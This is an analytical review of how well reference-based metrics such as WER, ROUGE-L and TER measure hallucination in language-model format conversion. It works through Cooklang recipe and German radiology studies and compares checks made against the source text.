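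XML puts each value between an opening and a closing tag, both of which contain the field's name. The default rule deletes the angle brackets but keeps the names, so `<quantity>2</quantity>` becomes `quantity 2 quantity`. If the ingredient above has tags for its name, quantity and unit, all inside an `ingredient` tag, it has eleven tokens, eight of which are tag names. A model that got the food, the amount and the unit all wrong would still score 8/11 = 0.727, and a more verbose format would raise that score.

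The rule also deletes words written in non-Latin alphabets. Gonella and colleagues found that it kept only about 2% of the tokens in their Bulgarian references and 5% of those in their Greek ones, all of them digits and names in Latin script. They supplied a tokenizer that recognizes all the scripts in their data. *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages* (2025) warns of zero or near-zero scores for non-Latin scripts unless the user provides a tokenizer, and *Regional Tiny Stories* (2025) describes a "Zero-ROUGE phenomenon" in Bengali text. A team that labels every output scoring below a cut-off such as 0.3 as a hallucination could label nearly all of its Bengali outputs that way.

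The score can also be far too high. In a Bulgarian version of the potato step, only the numbers 2 and 20 would remain. An output that replaced the potatoes with fish would score 1.0 if it kept both numbers.

Accented letters cause smaller errors of the same kind. "Purée" becomes the two tokens `pur` and `e`, neither of which matches "puree". *Scoring Without the Engine* (2026) reports that accented characters also end a token in an unrelated program for scoring web pages.

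### Normalization and word error rate

This kind of clean-up before scoring, called normalization, also changes word error rate (WER). With rouge-score's rule, A and F have a WER of 0, B has 0.1, D and E have 0.3 each, and C has 0.6. F had the highest WER of the six when the text was split into tokens at spaces.

Normalization makes sense when the differences it removes don't matter. Lin and Och scored translations with their original capital letters, in lower case, and in lower case with word endings stripped, because some of the systems they tested didn't produce proper capitals. They calculated WER on all three versions. Normalization is reasonable for news translations, where a missing capital is a minor flaw, but not for the symbols in Cooklang.

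Numbers are especially sensitive. Suppose the reference has "1,500 g" and the output has "1500 g". The usual ways of handling the comma give three different error rates:

- If the program leaves punctuation alone, one of the two reference tokens is wrong and the WER is 0.5.
- If it replaces the comma with a space, the reference becomes `1 500 g`. The output then needs a substitution and a deletion, so the WER is 2/3 = 0.667.
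- If it deletes the comma, the texts match and the WER is 0.

Deleting punctuation seems best here, but it also turns "1.5 kg" into "15 kg", which hides a tenfold error. "Twenty minutes" counts as an error against "20 minutes" unless the program converts one form into the other. Anyone checking numbers should first convert them to a common format, then remove punctuation from the rest of the text.

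### Reproducing a published score

ROUGE scores, like WER, depend on which program computes them. *CiteBench* (2022) reports that ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L rose by about 3 points out of 100 after a switch from one ROUGE package to another, made while rebuilding earlier systems for generating citation text. Unlike the first package, the second strips word endings by default (stemming), so "boiled" and "boiling" both match "boil". *CiteBench* also found that tokenization and the removal of common words affected the scores.

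Some programs don't compute an exact LCS. OpenMMLab's code finds the longest unbroken run of matching tokens, then looks for more matches on either side of it. With the reference "m n a x b y c" and the output "a p b q c m n", it finds only the two tokens "m n", although the LCS is "a b c", which has three.

A paper that reports either score therefore needs to give the details that a SacreBLEU signature records, such as the tokenizer and software version, and explain how it treated numbers. For ROUGE-L, it should also give the variant (sentence-level or summary-level), the value of β and any stemming. If it scores outputs against several references, it should explain how it combined them. Lin and Och take the best recall and the best precision separately, possibly from different references, so an output can score 1 without matching any reference exactly.

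Gonella and colleagues come close to this standard. They list the version of each package and state that their ROUGE-L is an F-score over the whole message as one sequence. They describe their replacement tokenizer and explain that they combined the scores by taking the median of 1,000 random resamples of the test results. They warn against using the scores to rank languages, because tokenization and grammar affect each language differently. They have released the generated texts they scored, so anyone who doubts the choice of tokenizer can rescore them with another.

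## How have these scores been used to report hallucination in format conversion?

In their Cooklang study, published in March 2025, Brach and colleagues converted recipes with four language models. They explicitly took GPT-4o's token error rate, the lowest of the four, as a sign that it hallucinated very little. A student report from Göttingen uses high ROUGE scores to draw a similar conclusion about radiology reports. Both studies scored the outputs against references rather than the source texts.

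### The Cooklang experiment

Brach and colleagues collected 1,098 recipes that exist both as plain text and in Cooklang, mostly from Cooklang's documentation and related GitHub repositories. The Cooklang version of each recipe served as the reference. The models received one of three inputs:

- the method alone, meaning the text of the cooking steps
- the method and a list of ingredients
- the method, the list and a description of Cooklang's syntax

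The ingredient lists came from Cooklang's command-line tool, which apparently extracted them from the Cooklang versions of the recipes. If so, the lists gave the models the exact names and amounts in the references.

There were also three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt has only instructions, and a few-shot prompt adds finished conversions as examples. The third kind came from MIPROv2, a program that searches for instructions and examples that score well. With four models and three inputs, this makes 36 combinations.

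Brach and colleagues also loaded the converted files into a Cooklang parser and took successful loading as confirmation that the conversion had worked. Successful loading is weak evidence of this, because Van Doren's tests show that a parser also accepts a step with no markup.

The first three columns of scores below are averages over all inputs and prompts. The last three break TER down by prompt.

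| Model | WER | ROUGE-L | TER | TER, zero-shot | TER, few-shot | TER, MIPROv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.389 | 0.813 | 1.526 | 1.673 | 1.447 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.481 | 0.755 | 2.038 | 3.030 | 1.582 | 1.502 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.551 | 0.738 | 2.280 | 3.841 | 1.463 | 1.536 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.592 | 0.691 | 2.609 | 3.811 | 1.871 | 2.144 |

GPT-4o with few-shot prompts had the lowest WER, 0.3509, and a ROUGE-L of 0.8209. Llama 3.3, also with few-shot prompts, had a slightly higher ROUGE-L, 0.8270. Brach and colleagues write that few-shot prompts gave the best results for every model, but in their table GPT-4o-mini does better on all three scores with MIPROv2 than with few-shot prompts.

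All four models date from 2024 and much stronger ones have replaced them, so their scores are now mostly of historical interest. The inference from TER to hallucination is still worth examining because anyone could make the same inference about a newer model.

### From TER to hallucination

Brach and colleagues interpret GPT-4o's mean TER of 1.5255 as "minimal hallucination or generation of content not grounded in the original text". They take GPT-4o-mini's 2.0381 to mean that it produces more ungrounded content, and they suggest that the two Llama models may tend to hallucinate.

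TER, like WER and ROUGE-L, compares an output with its reference, not with the original text. None of the study's scores came from a person comparing an output with its original recipe, so the study has no count of hallucinations to compare with TER.

Differences in TER may also reflect how well a model knows Cooklang's markup. About 88% of the TER gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini comes from the zero-shot prompts, and with MIPROv2 the two models are only 0.046 apart. For Llama 3.3, moving from zero-shot to few-shot prompts cut TER by 62%. Much of this drop is probably better markup, because the examples show the model where Cooklang's symbols and braces go. The examples may also have discouraged additions, since they show conversions that keep the original wording, but TER can't separate the two effects.

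Across the twelve pairs of model and prompt, TER has a correlation of 0.99 with WER and −0.99 with ROUGE-L. (A correlation of 1 or −1 means that one score predicts the other perfectly along a straight line.) A measure of invention should sometimes disagree with measures of general similarity, but here TER adds almost nothing to WER. These correlations are based on averages over many recipes, and the scores may diverge more on single recipes. For the averages, though, there is no reason to call TER a measure of hallucination and WER a measure of word accuracy.

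WER and TER sometimes move in opposite directions when the input changes. When Llama 3.3 received the ingredient list, its WER worsened slightly, from 0.597 to 0.606, while its TER improved from 2.49 to 2.31. The clearest case is Llama 3.1, whose WER improved from 0.613 to 0.587 but whose TER worsened from 2.42 to 3.00 when it received the syntax description in addition to the ingredient list. The small model may have copied some of the description's sample ingredients into the recipes, which would be hallucination, or it may only have made more markup errors. Reading a few dozen outputs would probably show which happened.

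*Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* separates errors in form from errors in content by computing the same error rate twice for translations into invented languages, once with the grammatical tags attached to each word and once with the word stems only. A Cooklang evaluation could similarly score each output with and without its markup. Output F's WER would fall from 0.857 to 0, so its errors are clearly in the markup. The second score still wouldn't distinguish invented words from legitimate variation.

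### How TER could be larger than 1

Brach and colleagues' TER can hardly be an ordinary translation edit rate on the whole text, even though they sometimes call it that. With the same tokens and a single reference, such a rate could not exceed WER, but GPT-4o's TER is almost four times its WER. An average of 1.53 would also be worse than the score of an empty output, which is 1.

Their definition suggests a different calculation, in which the program splits each recipe into Cooklang elements (ingredients, cookware and cooking steps) and computes a rate "for each element". The definition does not specify how these rates are combined into one number. They are possibly added up, which would easily produce values above 1.

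The table shows how that would affect the six outputs. It assumes that each marked ingredient or piece of cookware is one token, that the program compares these tokens as strings, and that the rate for the step is the translation edit rate with tokens split at spaces.

| Output | Ungrounded content | Ingredients | Cookware | Step | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (empty braces) | no | 0 | 1 | 0.143 | 1.143 |
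| B (3 kg) | yes | 1 | 0 | 0.143 | 1.143 |
| C (moved phrase) | no | 0 | 0 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| D (added salt) | yes | 1 | 0 | 0.429 | 1.429 |
| E (missing timer) | no | 0 | 0 | 0.286 | 0.286 |
| F (no markup) | no | 1 | 1 | 0.857 | 2.857 |

This formula is a guess, but it gives scores of about the right size. F gets by far the worst score although it contains nothing invented, and its 2.857 is close to what GPT-4o-mini averaged without examples. If Brach and colleagues used something like this formula, their TER mostly measures whether the model marked up the right things in the right way, which is useful to know about a converter but is not hallucination.

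Whatever the formula was, the lowest score among four models can only show that GPT-4o's output was closest to the references. Calling its hallucination "minimal" would require a baseline, such as the TER of outputs that a person had found free of invented content.

### Amounts that are not in the method

The study prints one of its few-shot examples, a recipe for ciabatta with smoked salmon. The recipe gives amounts in its ingredient list but not in its method. The Cooklang version has them in braces, as in `@ciabatta{50%g}`.

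A model that receives only the method can't infer that the recipe needs 50 g of ciabatta, so the faithful conversion would mark the ciabatta as an ingredient and leave out the amount. The reference has 79 tokens if we remove the stray spaces in the printed listing and then split the text at spaces. Five of these tokens contain an amount in grams, so the faithful conversion has a WER of 5/79 = 0.063.

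Suppose another model makes up all five amounts and happens to guess one correctly. Its WER is 4/79 = 0.051, so it scores better than the model that made up nothing.

This may help explain why the ingredient lists improved the scores so much. Averaged over the prompts, GPT-4o's TER fell from 1.81 to 1.40 when it received the list, and its ROUGE-L rose from 0.76 to 0.84. Some of the improvement could come from fewer invented amounts. But a model that had faithfully left the amounts out would also score better once the list supplied them.

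For the ciabatta recipe, returning the plain method unchanged, with no markup, gives a WER of 13/79 = 0.165, less than half of GPT-4o's average of 0.389. One recipe can't represent all 1,098, and others may need more markup, but the gap suggests that the models changed a good deal more than the markup, or that many references differ from the plain recipes in other ways. Computing WER between each plain recipe and its reference would give a baseline, showing how much of the error rate was there before any model processed the text.

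### Ingredients, units and amounts

Brach and colleagues also used three scores made for recipes, which are closer to what a cook cares about. The ingredient score is 1 if the output contains every ingredient in the reference and 0 otherwise. The unit score is 1 if every unit is right and 0 if any is wrong or missing, and the amount score works the same way.

GPT-4o identified all the ingredients in 33% of cases, GPT-4o-mini in 29.6%, Llama 3.3 in 25.9% and Llama 3.1 in 21.6%. GPT-4o with MIPROv2 prompts had the best results for units (30.2%) and amounts (29.0%).

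These figures look much worse than a ROUGE-L above 0.8, partly because the scores are strict. If a recipe has eight ingredients and a model gets each amount right 86% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all eight right in about 30% of recipes. The ingredient score also requires an exact string match, so a harmless difference in spelling counts as a missing ingredient. Brach and colleagues acknowledge that this probably underestimates the models' performance.

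The four models rank in the same order by ingredient score as by TER. This only weakly supports TER as a measure of hallucination, because WER and ROUGE-L also give that order, and a generally better model would probably come first on nearly any score.

TER agrees less closely with the unit and amount scores when prompts are compared. GPT-4o had its lowest TER with few-shot prompts but its best unit and amount scores with MIPROv2, although the difference in TER was tiny. Llama 3.1 did slightly better on amounts with zero-shot prompts, where its TER was 3.81, than with the other prompts, where its TER was around 2. The model could have invented far more of other things with zero-shot prompts, but in this case TER evidently didn't track wrong amounts, which are among the most harmful inventions in a recipe.

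The amount score distinguishes output A from output B, which WER and ROUGE-L can't do when tokens are split at spaces. A would score 1 and B, with its extra kilogram of potatoes, would score 0. Output D would probably get the maximum on all three scores despite the added salt, because it contains every ingredient in the reference with the right amount and unit.

Brach and colleagues also chart missing and wrongly added ingredients separately for each model. The count of wrongly added ingredients comes closest in the study to measuring invented content, but it can include ingredients the model didn't invent. An ingredient that the recipe mentions but the reference leaves unmarked would count as added. An ingredient spelled differently from the reference would count as both added and missing.

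People now use language models for this conversion. Cooklang's guide for developers lists an importer that takes a recipe's web address and uses a language model, by default one of OpenAI's, to write the Cooklang file. The guide also points to official tests, each with a recipe and the expected result. These tests check whether a parser reads Cooklang correctly, so they can't be used to check whether an imported recipe has the same amounts as the web page.

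### German radiology reports

Radiologists in Germany usually divide a report into the patient's history, the method of examination, the findings and an assessment. In *Radiology Report Formatting using LLMs*, an internship report at the University of Göttingen, Madde (2026) trained five models to produce this structure, using 608,983 reports from a single institution. Madde had no real dictations and had to derive the inputs from the finished reports.

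For one task, a program made each report look like the output of speech recognition. It removed the layout, wrote out units and abbreviations, and often dropped punctuation and capitals or inserted filler words such as "ähm". For another task, Llama 3.1 70B rewrote the reports as informal notes. The models then had to restore the original report, which also served as the reference.

Two further tasks were used for comparison. In one, the models had to write the assessment from the other three sections. In the other, they continued their general training on the text of the reports. Besides ROUGE, Madde used BERTScore, which compares words by the numerical representations a language model assigns to them, so synonyms can match.

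| Task | ROUGE-L, lowest to highest model | BERTScore, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| restore from simulated dictation | 0.72–0.94 | 0.89–0.96 |
| restore from informal notes | 0.72–0.79 | 0.73–0.78 |
| write the assessment | 0.12–0.20 | 0.65–0.70 |
| continued training on reports | 0.37–0.39 | 0.93–0.94 |

Madde writes that a model with high scores on all the metrics produces text that is "both lexically faithful and semantically accurate" relative to the references. This claim is limited to agreement with the references, but Madde goes further in the discussion and expects language models to convert dictated text into formatted reports reliably.

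The simulated dictations can't support that conclusion, because they already contain nearly every word of the answer. Madde prints one short report together with its simulated dictation. In lower case and without punctuation, the report has 92 tokens and the dictation has 86, with 82 matching in order. Returning the dictation unchanged would therefore give a ROUGE-L of 164/178 = 0.921. Four of the five models averaged less than that over the test set, though one of them, Llama 3.3 70B, was only just below at 0.920. Other reports may give a different baseline, especially if filler words were added to their dictations, but a score above 0.9 is clearly not much of an achievement on this task.

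A dangerous error in the same report would lower ROUGE-L only slightly. The report describes pain and a small urinary stone on the patient's right side, and the word "rechts" (right) occurs six times. If a model restored the report perfectly but wrote "links" (left) every time, 86 of the 92 tokens would still match and ROUGE-L would be 0.935. The best model in the study, Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 0.938.

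Madde's limitations section warns that a text with a high ROUGE score may still put a finding on the wrong side of the body, and suggests that future work could use a stronger language model to judge clinical correctness.

The informal notes have the same kind of problem as the ciabatta recipe. Madde describes the restructuring tasks as ones where the input already holds all the necessary information, but in the printed example, Llama's notes leave out the scanner type and radiation dose, both of which are in the reference. A model can match the reference only by supplying a dose that isn't in its input, and training on such pairs could teach it to do so. It would be worth checking how many of the 1,500 training samples have this problem before using the method on patients' reports.

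Low scores are just as hard to interpret. The models scored between 0.12 and 0.20 when they wrote assessments, and Madde concludes that models are far more reliable at reformatting than at producing new clinical content. This is very likely true, but the scores exaggerate the difference because a restored report has essentially one correct wording. Two radiologists can write equally good assessments in different words, as Madde points out, so an assessment that scores 0.2 could be entirely right.

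### Faithfulness in surveys and reviews

The interpretation in these two studies has some basis in the wider literature. Surveys of hallucination list ROUGE among the measures of faithfulness, and some formal definitions of hallucination make comparison with reference answers seem like the natural test. In *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) define a set of correct responses for each query and count any response outside the set as a hallucination. They note that this includes a response with the same meaning in a different form, and leave it to other methods to recognize equivalent meanings.

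Their set may contain many responses, but a conversion study usually has one reference per text. If the set contains only that reference, all six recipe outputs are hallucinations, including the one that differs only by an empty pair of braces. An error rate would then measure hallucination well, but only because the definition counts every difference as a hallucination.

A separate faithfulness score doesn't necessarily solve this. *Structuring the Unstructured* (2025), a review of methods for turning text into structured data, reports faithfulness alongside precision and recall. On InstructIE, a dataset for extracting facts from text, a fine-tuned R1-Distill-Llama-8B had a precision of 71.8 out of 100, recall of 33.4 and faithfulness of 37.3. A fine-tuned Mistral-7B had lower precision (59.8) but higher recall (45.4) and faithfulness (44.6).

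A larger share of the first model's output was correct, but its faithfulness score was lower, apparently because it left more out. If omissions lower the score, a developer who wants fewer invented facts would learn more from the precision column than from the one labelled faithfulness.

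## What can a comparison with a reference show about ungrounded content?

To conclude from a low error rate that a model invented little, an evaluator has to get from "close to the reference" to "grounded in the source". That step depends on three premises:

- The reference is itself grounded in the source.
- The source has nearly one correct output, so most differences from the reference are mistakes.
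- Other differences don't swamp the inventions, so the total rises and falls with them.

All three can fail, and much of the evidence comes from medical notes.

### References with ungrounded content

Some doctors now use software that drafts the clinical note from the audio of a consultation. Evaluators often compare the draft with a clinician's note. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited 98 clinician notes from two public collections, PriMock57 and ACI-Bench, against the transcripts of the consultations. Not counting valid paraphrases, every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the average was 10.7 per note in PriMock57 and 7.1 in ACI-Bench.

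Missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies in PriMock57. Outright errors came next, followed by uncertain statements written as certain. In one case, "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. An output identical to such a note would have a WER of 0 and contain the same errors. Missing facts distort the score in the other direction, because when a model correctly includes one, the extra words count as errors. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) likewise says that treating the clinician's note as the truth confuses invented content with content that is true of the visit but nobody wrote down.

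In *FactsR* (2025), which describes a system for writing medical notes, clinicians' notes scored 0.922 for groundedness in the transcript, while notes that a model wrote directly from the transcript scored 0.971. A model could therefore move closer to a clinician's reference note by becoming less grounded. Ungrounded content in a clinician's note can still be correct, since a doctor can see the patient and may know things that nobody said aloud. But a model that receives only the transcript would have to guess those things.

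References in older datasets also contain ungrounded content. *Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization* (2023) found that 20 of 50 reference summaries contained information that wasn't in the chart. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022) found that fewer than 2,000 reference summaries of hospital records had all their named entities in the source notes.

The ciabatta recipe in the Cooklang study was another case, because its reference contained amounts that the method lacked. This flaw is easy to find in recipes. Before running any model, a developer can use a short program to list the numbers in each reference that don't occur in its source.

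### More than one correct output

Output C is a correct conversion that only moves a phrase, but it needs four edits to match the reference. Longer texts leave more room for such differences. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared AI drafts from 200 medical visits with the notes that clinicians signed. They found 1,804 word-level edits: 556 insertions, 393 deletions and 855 replacements. They sorted the edited passages by hand because similarity scores don't show what changed.

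Some edits changed only the wording. Clinicians replaced a lay term with a medical one ("pain" became "myalgia"), or the reverse, in 7.2% of the passages, and they changed the use of abbreviations ("right arm" became "R arm") in 4.5%. Edits to clinical content were much more common. For example, 40.0% of the passages had a change to a test or procedure and 27.3% had a change to a medication.

Even an edit to clinical content doesn't necessarily remove a hallucination. One clinician changed "Cramping" to "Cramping at night", which added a detail to a correct but incomplete draft. Others deleted symptoms that nothing in the visit supported. Guo and colleagues categorized edits by subject, so both changes fall under "symptom", and the study can't show how many of the 1,804 edits corrected a hallucination.

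Interviews with clinicians in *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* suggest that many edits are made for reasons other than accuracy. One clinician found the drafts "too wordy and paragraphy". Others cut repeated plans and replaced informal language so that the note would look professional. A faithful draft could therefore have a high error rate when compared with the edited note.

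### Five kinds of edits in one total

The edits between an output and its reference can be ungrounded additions (a), wrong values (w), omissions (o), legitimate variation (v) or format errors (f). If each edit belongs to one kind, then

$$S + D + I = a + w + o + v + f$$

Only a and w count inventions. Here are the edits for the six recipe outputs, with tokens split at spaces:

| Output | Ungrounded additions | Wrong values | Omissions | Legitimate variation | Format errors | Total |
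|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (empty braces) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B (3 kg) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C (moved phrase) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| D (added salt) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| E (missing timer) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| F (no markup) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The total number of edits doesn't show how many there are of each of the five kinds. Three edits can be divided among the five kinds in 35 ways, and in 10 of those the model invented nothing. Publishing the substitutions, deletions and insertions separately helps only a little, because C has two insertions although it adds no information, and a synonym counts as a substitution just as a wrong amount does.

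One edit can also contain two errors. If a model writes `potatoes{3%kg}`, it has dropped the `@` and changed the amount, but a program that splits the text at spaces counts only one substitution.

In long texts, harmless edits can easily hide an invention. Suppose a recipe's reference has 200 tokens and the output has 30 harmless edits. One wrong amount raises the WER from 0.150 to 0.155. If a new prompt led the model to write `#pot{}` instead of `#pot` in two more places, the WER would rise by twice as much.

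Giving important edits more weight seems to make edit distance a better predictor of editing effort. *MindCopilot* (Fang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared several scores with the time people spent editing AI suggestions. Levenshtein distance had a correlation of 0.587 with editing time, and an edit distance that gives more weight to factual corrections and changes of meaning reached 0.686. ROUGE-L's correlation was −0.498, negative because more overlap leaves less to edit. According to the paper, ordinary edit distances did worse because weighting all edits equally overemphasizes superficial changes. Editing time isn't a measure of hallucination, though, and people spend no time correcting a fluent invention they don't notice.

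### What a low score guarantees

A WER of 0 means the output and the reference have the same tokens in the same order. If the program hasn't deleted symbols that carry meaning, the two texts make the same claims. The output is then grounded if the reference is, and any invented amount in the reference also appears in the output.

A weaker guarantee holds for scores above 0. When a program aligns the two texts, each output token is a match, a substitution or an insertion. A new token, meaning one that occurs nowhere in the reference, can't be a match, so

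$$\text{new tokens} \le S + I \le \text{WER} \times N$$

ROUGE-L gives a similar limit. New tokens can't belong to the longest common subsequence, so for an output of n tokens with precision P,

$$\frac{\text{new tokens}}{n} \le \frac{n - \text{LCS}}{n} = 1 - P$$

If the reference is grounded, any word that the model brought in from outside the source must be among these new tokens, but new tokens can also come from the source. Output D has three new tokens, equal to its limit, and all three are invented. F has six, including `potatoes` without its `@`, and all six are in the source. C has none, although its limit is two. S + I is therefore an upper limit on new vocabulary and can be far above the actual number.

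Papers usually report the F-score instead of precision. Recall can't exceed 1, so with β = 1 the precision is at least F/(2 − F). This bound also holds for averages over many texts because F/(2 − F) is convex. GPT-4o's average ROUGE-L in the Cooklang study was 0.813, so its average precision was at least 0.685 if the study used β = 1. On average, up to 31.5% of the tokens in an output could therefore be absent from the reference. Most of them may well have been harmless, but the score alone doesn't rule out a lot of invented content.

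### False claims without new words

A limit on the number of new tokens doesn't limit the number of false claims. Suppose the reference is "do not stir" and the output is "do stir". The only edit is a deletion, so S + I is 0 and precision is 1. Both limits correctly give zero new tokens, but the output means the opposite of the reference.

Medical drafts contain less obvious cases. Guo and colleagues give the example of a clinician changing "due to" to "likely due to". The draft had presented a probable cause as certain, but a comparison with the final note shows only one missing word. In about 4% of the edited passages, clinicians made a statement more or less certain.

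A single changed token can also make several claims false. If a report lists five findings under the heading "left kidney" and the model changes "left" to "right", all five are now about the wrong kidney. The count of new tokens is 1, or 0 if "right" occurs elsewhere in the reference.

### Ranking two systems

Evaluators often care less about the exact error rate than about which system is better. The ranking can be wrong too. Take the source "add 1 tsp of salt and simmer for 10 minutes" and the outputs of two systems:

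| Text | Wording | Ungrounded content | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | `add @salt{1%tsp} and simmer for ~{10%minutes}` | no | – |
| Literal system | `add @salt{1%tbsp} and simmer for ~{10%minutes}` | yes | 1/6 = 0.167 |
| Freer system | `add @salt{1%tsp} then let simmer ~{10%minutes}` | no | 3/6 = 0.500 |

The literal system triples the salt, since a tablespoon is three teaspoons. The freer system changes a few small words and adds no ungrounded content, but its WER is three times as high. If both systems behaved like this on every recipe, a larger test set would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

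Martin and Van Durme compared three methods of updating English Wikipedia articles, in which a language model added material from other languages' editions. In one method, the model worked from the raw text of those editions. In the other two, it worked from a list of claims extracted from that text, filtered in one method and unfiltered in the other. Martin and Van Durme measured how much each article changed and what share of its claims the source documents supported.

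| Material given to the model | Word edits per 100 words of the old article | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| filtered claims | 131 | 0.878 |
| unfiltered claims | 92 | 0.853 |
| raw text | 138 | 0.837 |

The method with the fewest edits wasn't the most faithful. The task was to add material, so the edit rate doesn't measure errors, but the figures show that the amount of change and faithfulness can vary separately.

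A ranking by error rate is sometimes right. Let E be a system's total edits on a test set, H the edits that invent something and R all the rest, so that E = H + R. For two systems,

$$H_2 - H_1 = (E_2 - E_1) - (R_2 - R_1)$$

The system with fewer total edits also has fewer edits that invent content if the two systems' counts of harmless edits differ by less than their totals do. This condition is plausible for two versions of one model that use the same prompt and follow the same markup conventions. It is much less plausible for models from different developers, which may phrase things differently.

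An evaluator can test the assumption by classifying the edits in a sample of outputs by hand. This also measures the rate of invented content directly, so the error rate is then mainly useful as a low-effort warning between samples. A sudden rise suggests that someone should look at the outputs again.

### Comparing the output with the source

A more direct check is to list the words in the output that don't occur in the source. The simplest program for this removes the markup and ignores function words such as "in" and "with". The source here is `boil 2 kg of potatoes in a pot for 20 minutes`.

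| Output | Ungrounded content | Content words absent from the source |
|---|---|---|
| A (empty braces) | no | none |
| B (3 kg) | yes | 3 |
| C (moved phrase) | no | none |
| D (added salt) | yes | season, salt |
| E (missing timer) | no | none |
| F (no markup) | no | none |

The check flags B and D and passes the others, which no cut-off on WER or ROUGE-L could do. It also needs no reference. *ATLANTIS at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) uses a similar rule as a baseline for finding hallucinations in answers to questions. The rule flags every token that doesn't appear in the retrieved context.

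The check is easy to break, though. If a model writes `#saucepan` instead of `#pot`, the program flags a harmless synonym. It would also flag "2000 g" and "twenty minutes". On the other hand, it finds nothing wrong with this output:

`boil @potatoes{20%kg} in a #pot for ~{2%minutes}`

Suppose a recipe calls for boiling two kilograms of potatoes for twenty minutes, and the rewritten version swaps the numbers, so the cook is told to boil twenty kilograms for two minutes. Every word and number in the rewritten version is still in the source.

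Checking pairs of neighboring words would reveal the swap, because "20 kg" and "2 minutes" don't occur in the source. But Cooklang puts the amount after the ingredient, so even the correct output A has three pairs that the source lacks, such as "potatoes 2", and the swapped version has six. Checking longer sequences of words catches more errors of this kind but also raises more false alarms.

Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, use two scores that combine short and long matches. A program divides the output into fragments f that occur word for word in the source. For an output A of |A| tokens, copy coverage κ and copy density δ are

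$$\kappa = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{f}|f|, \qquad \delta = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{f}|f|^2$$

Coverage is the share of the output that was copied, and density gives more weight to long copied fragments. Without markup, the recipe's output A and the swapped version both have a coverage of 1, but A has a density of 4.2 and the swapped version 2.2. But density is no better for identifying legitimate variation. The faithful output C has a density of 2.4 because its phrases are in a different order, while B, with its extra kilogram, has 3.9.

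Long and colleagues calculated both scores for six models' answers to 839 questions from RAGTruth, a dataset in which people have marked the hallucinated words. Models that copied more produced fewer hallucinated words. This supports the general idea, but the comparison covers only six models, which may have differed in other ways. In format conversion, every competent model copies most of the text, so coverage will be close to 1 for all of them, and synonyms could account for much of the remaining difference between models.

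### How well source checks work

Chang, Tomanek and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics*, measured how much synonyms matter. Their model received arguments for and against a controversial position and had to present them without adding any. They used ROUGE-1 precision, the share of response words that match a word in the supplied arguments, as a hallucination score. This score needs no reference because the supplied arguments are the source.

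Chang and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a response with a hallucination gets a worse score than one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. They also made artificial hallucinations by deleting an argument from the input and keeping the response that used it. They repeated this test with paraphrased input arguments.

| Test | Word overlap with the source | Trained language-model classifier |
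|---|---|---|
| natural hallucinations | 0.840 | 0.953 |
| artificial, original wording | 0.772 | 0.998 |
| artificial, paraphrased input | 0.680 | 0.977 |

Paraphrasing reduced the overlap score's advantage over guessing by about a third but hardly affected the classifier. Chang and colleagues recommend word overlap as a baseline for tasks with little paraphrasing, which include most format conversion. Word overlap was less reliable for locating the invented words, with an AUC of 0.673 on natural hallucinations.

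The check is simpler when a task requires exact quotation. In *SEER*, Sampath, Aran and Mower Provost (2025) asked language models to find the phrases in a text that express emotion, and counted a phrase as hallucinated if it didn't occur word for word in the text, ignoring capitals and punctuation. On single sentences, the three worst models, all fairly small, had hallucination rates between 12.3% and 16.3%. In another version of the task, which is close to adding markup, models had to copy the whole passage and put asterisks around the phrases. Rates were 5% or less, but Sampath and colleagues tested only larger models on this version.

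If a task only adds symbols, a program can delete them from the output and compare the rest with the source. Any difference is a change the model made. This test is too strict for Cooklang, where "2 kg of potatoes" correctly becomes `@potatoes{2%kg}`, which drops "of" and changes the word order.

Comparisons with scanned or converted documents need to tolerate more differences. In *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted facts from papers and quoted a supporting passage for each. At a threshold of 80% similarity, 7.7% of the passages had no match in the paper. The rate fell to 1.4% without text about tables and figures, so most of the mismatches probably had more to do with how software reads tables than with invention. The tolerance also lets small errors through, since changing 2 kg to 3 kg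 in the potato step leaves the sentence 97.8% similar to the original.

Other checks cover only names. In *Evaluating Small Decoder-Only Language Models for Grammar Correction and Text Simplification*, Lamelas (2026) counted an output as hallucinated if it contained a named entity that the input lacked. Lamelas's fine-tuned small models did worse on this measure than GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The check would miss output D, because salt isn't a named entity, and it could count the correction of a misspelled name as a hallucination.

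In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek V3 to convert Italian tax-court judgments into XML, then checked whether each legal citation in the XML also occurred in the judgment. Their program looks for the citation's text, then for its standard identifier, and finally for its number with the right year within 100 characters. Legal principles, such as proportionality, must occur in the judgment and be on a list of 182 accepted principles.

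Two tax-law experts examined 264 citations from 50 judgments and found that 31 were hallucinated. The program removed 29 of these, along with 7 valid citations, which cut the hallucination rate from 11.7% to 0.9%. The list of principles helped a good deal, because 12 of the 31 were phrases that occurred in the judgment but weren't legal principles, and searching the judgment alone would not have caught them.

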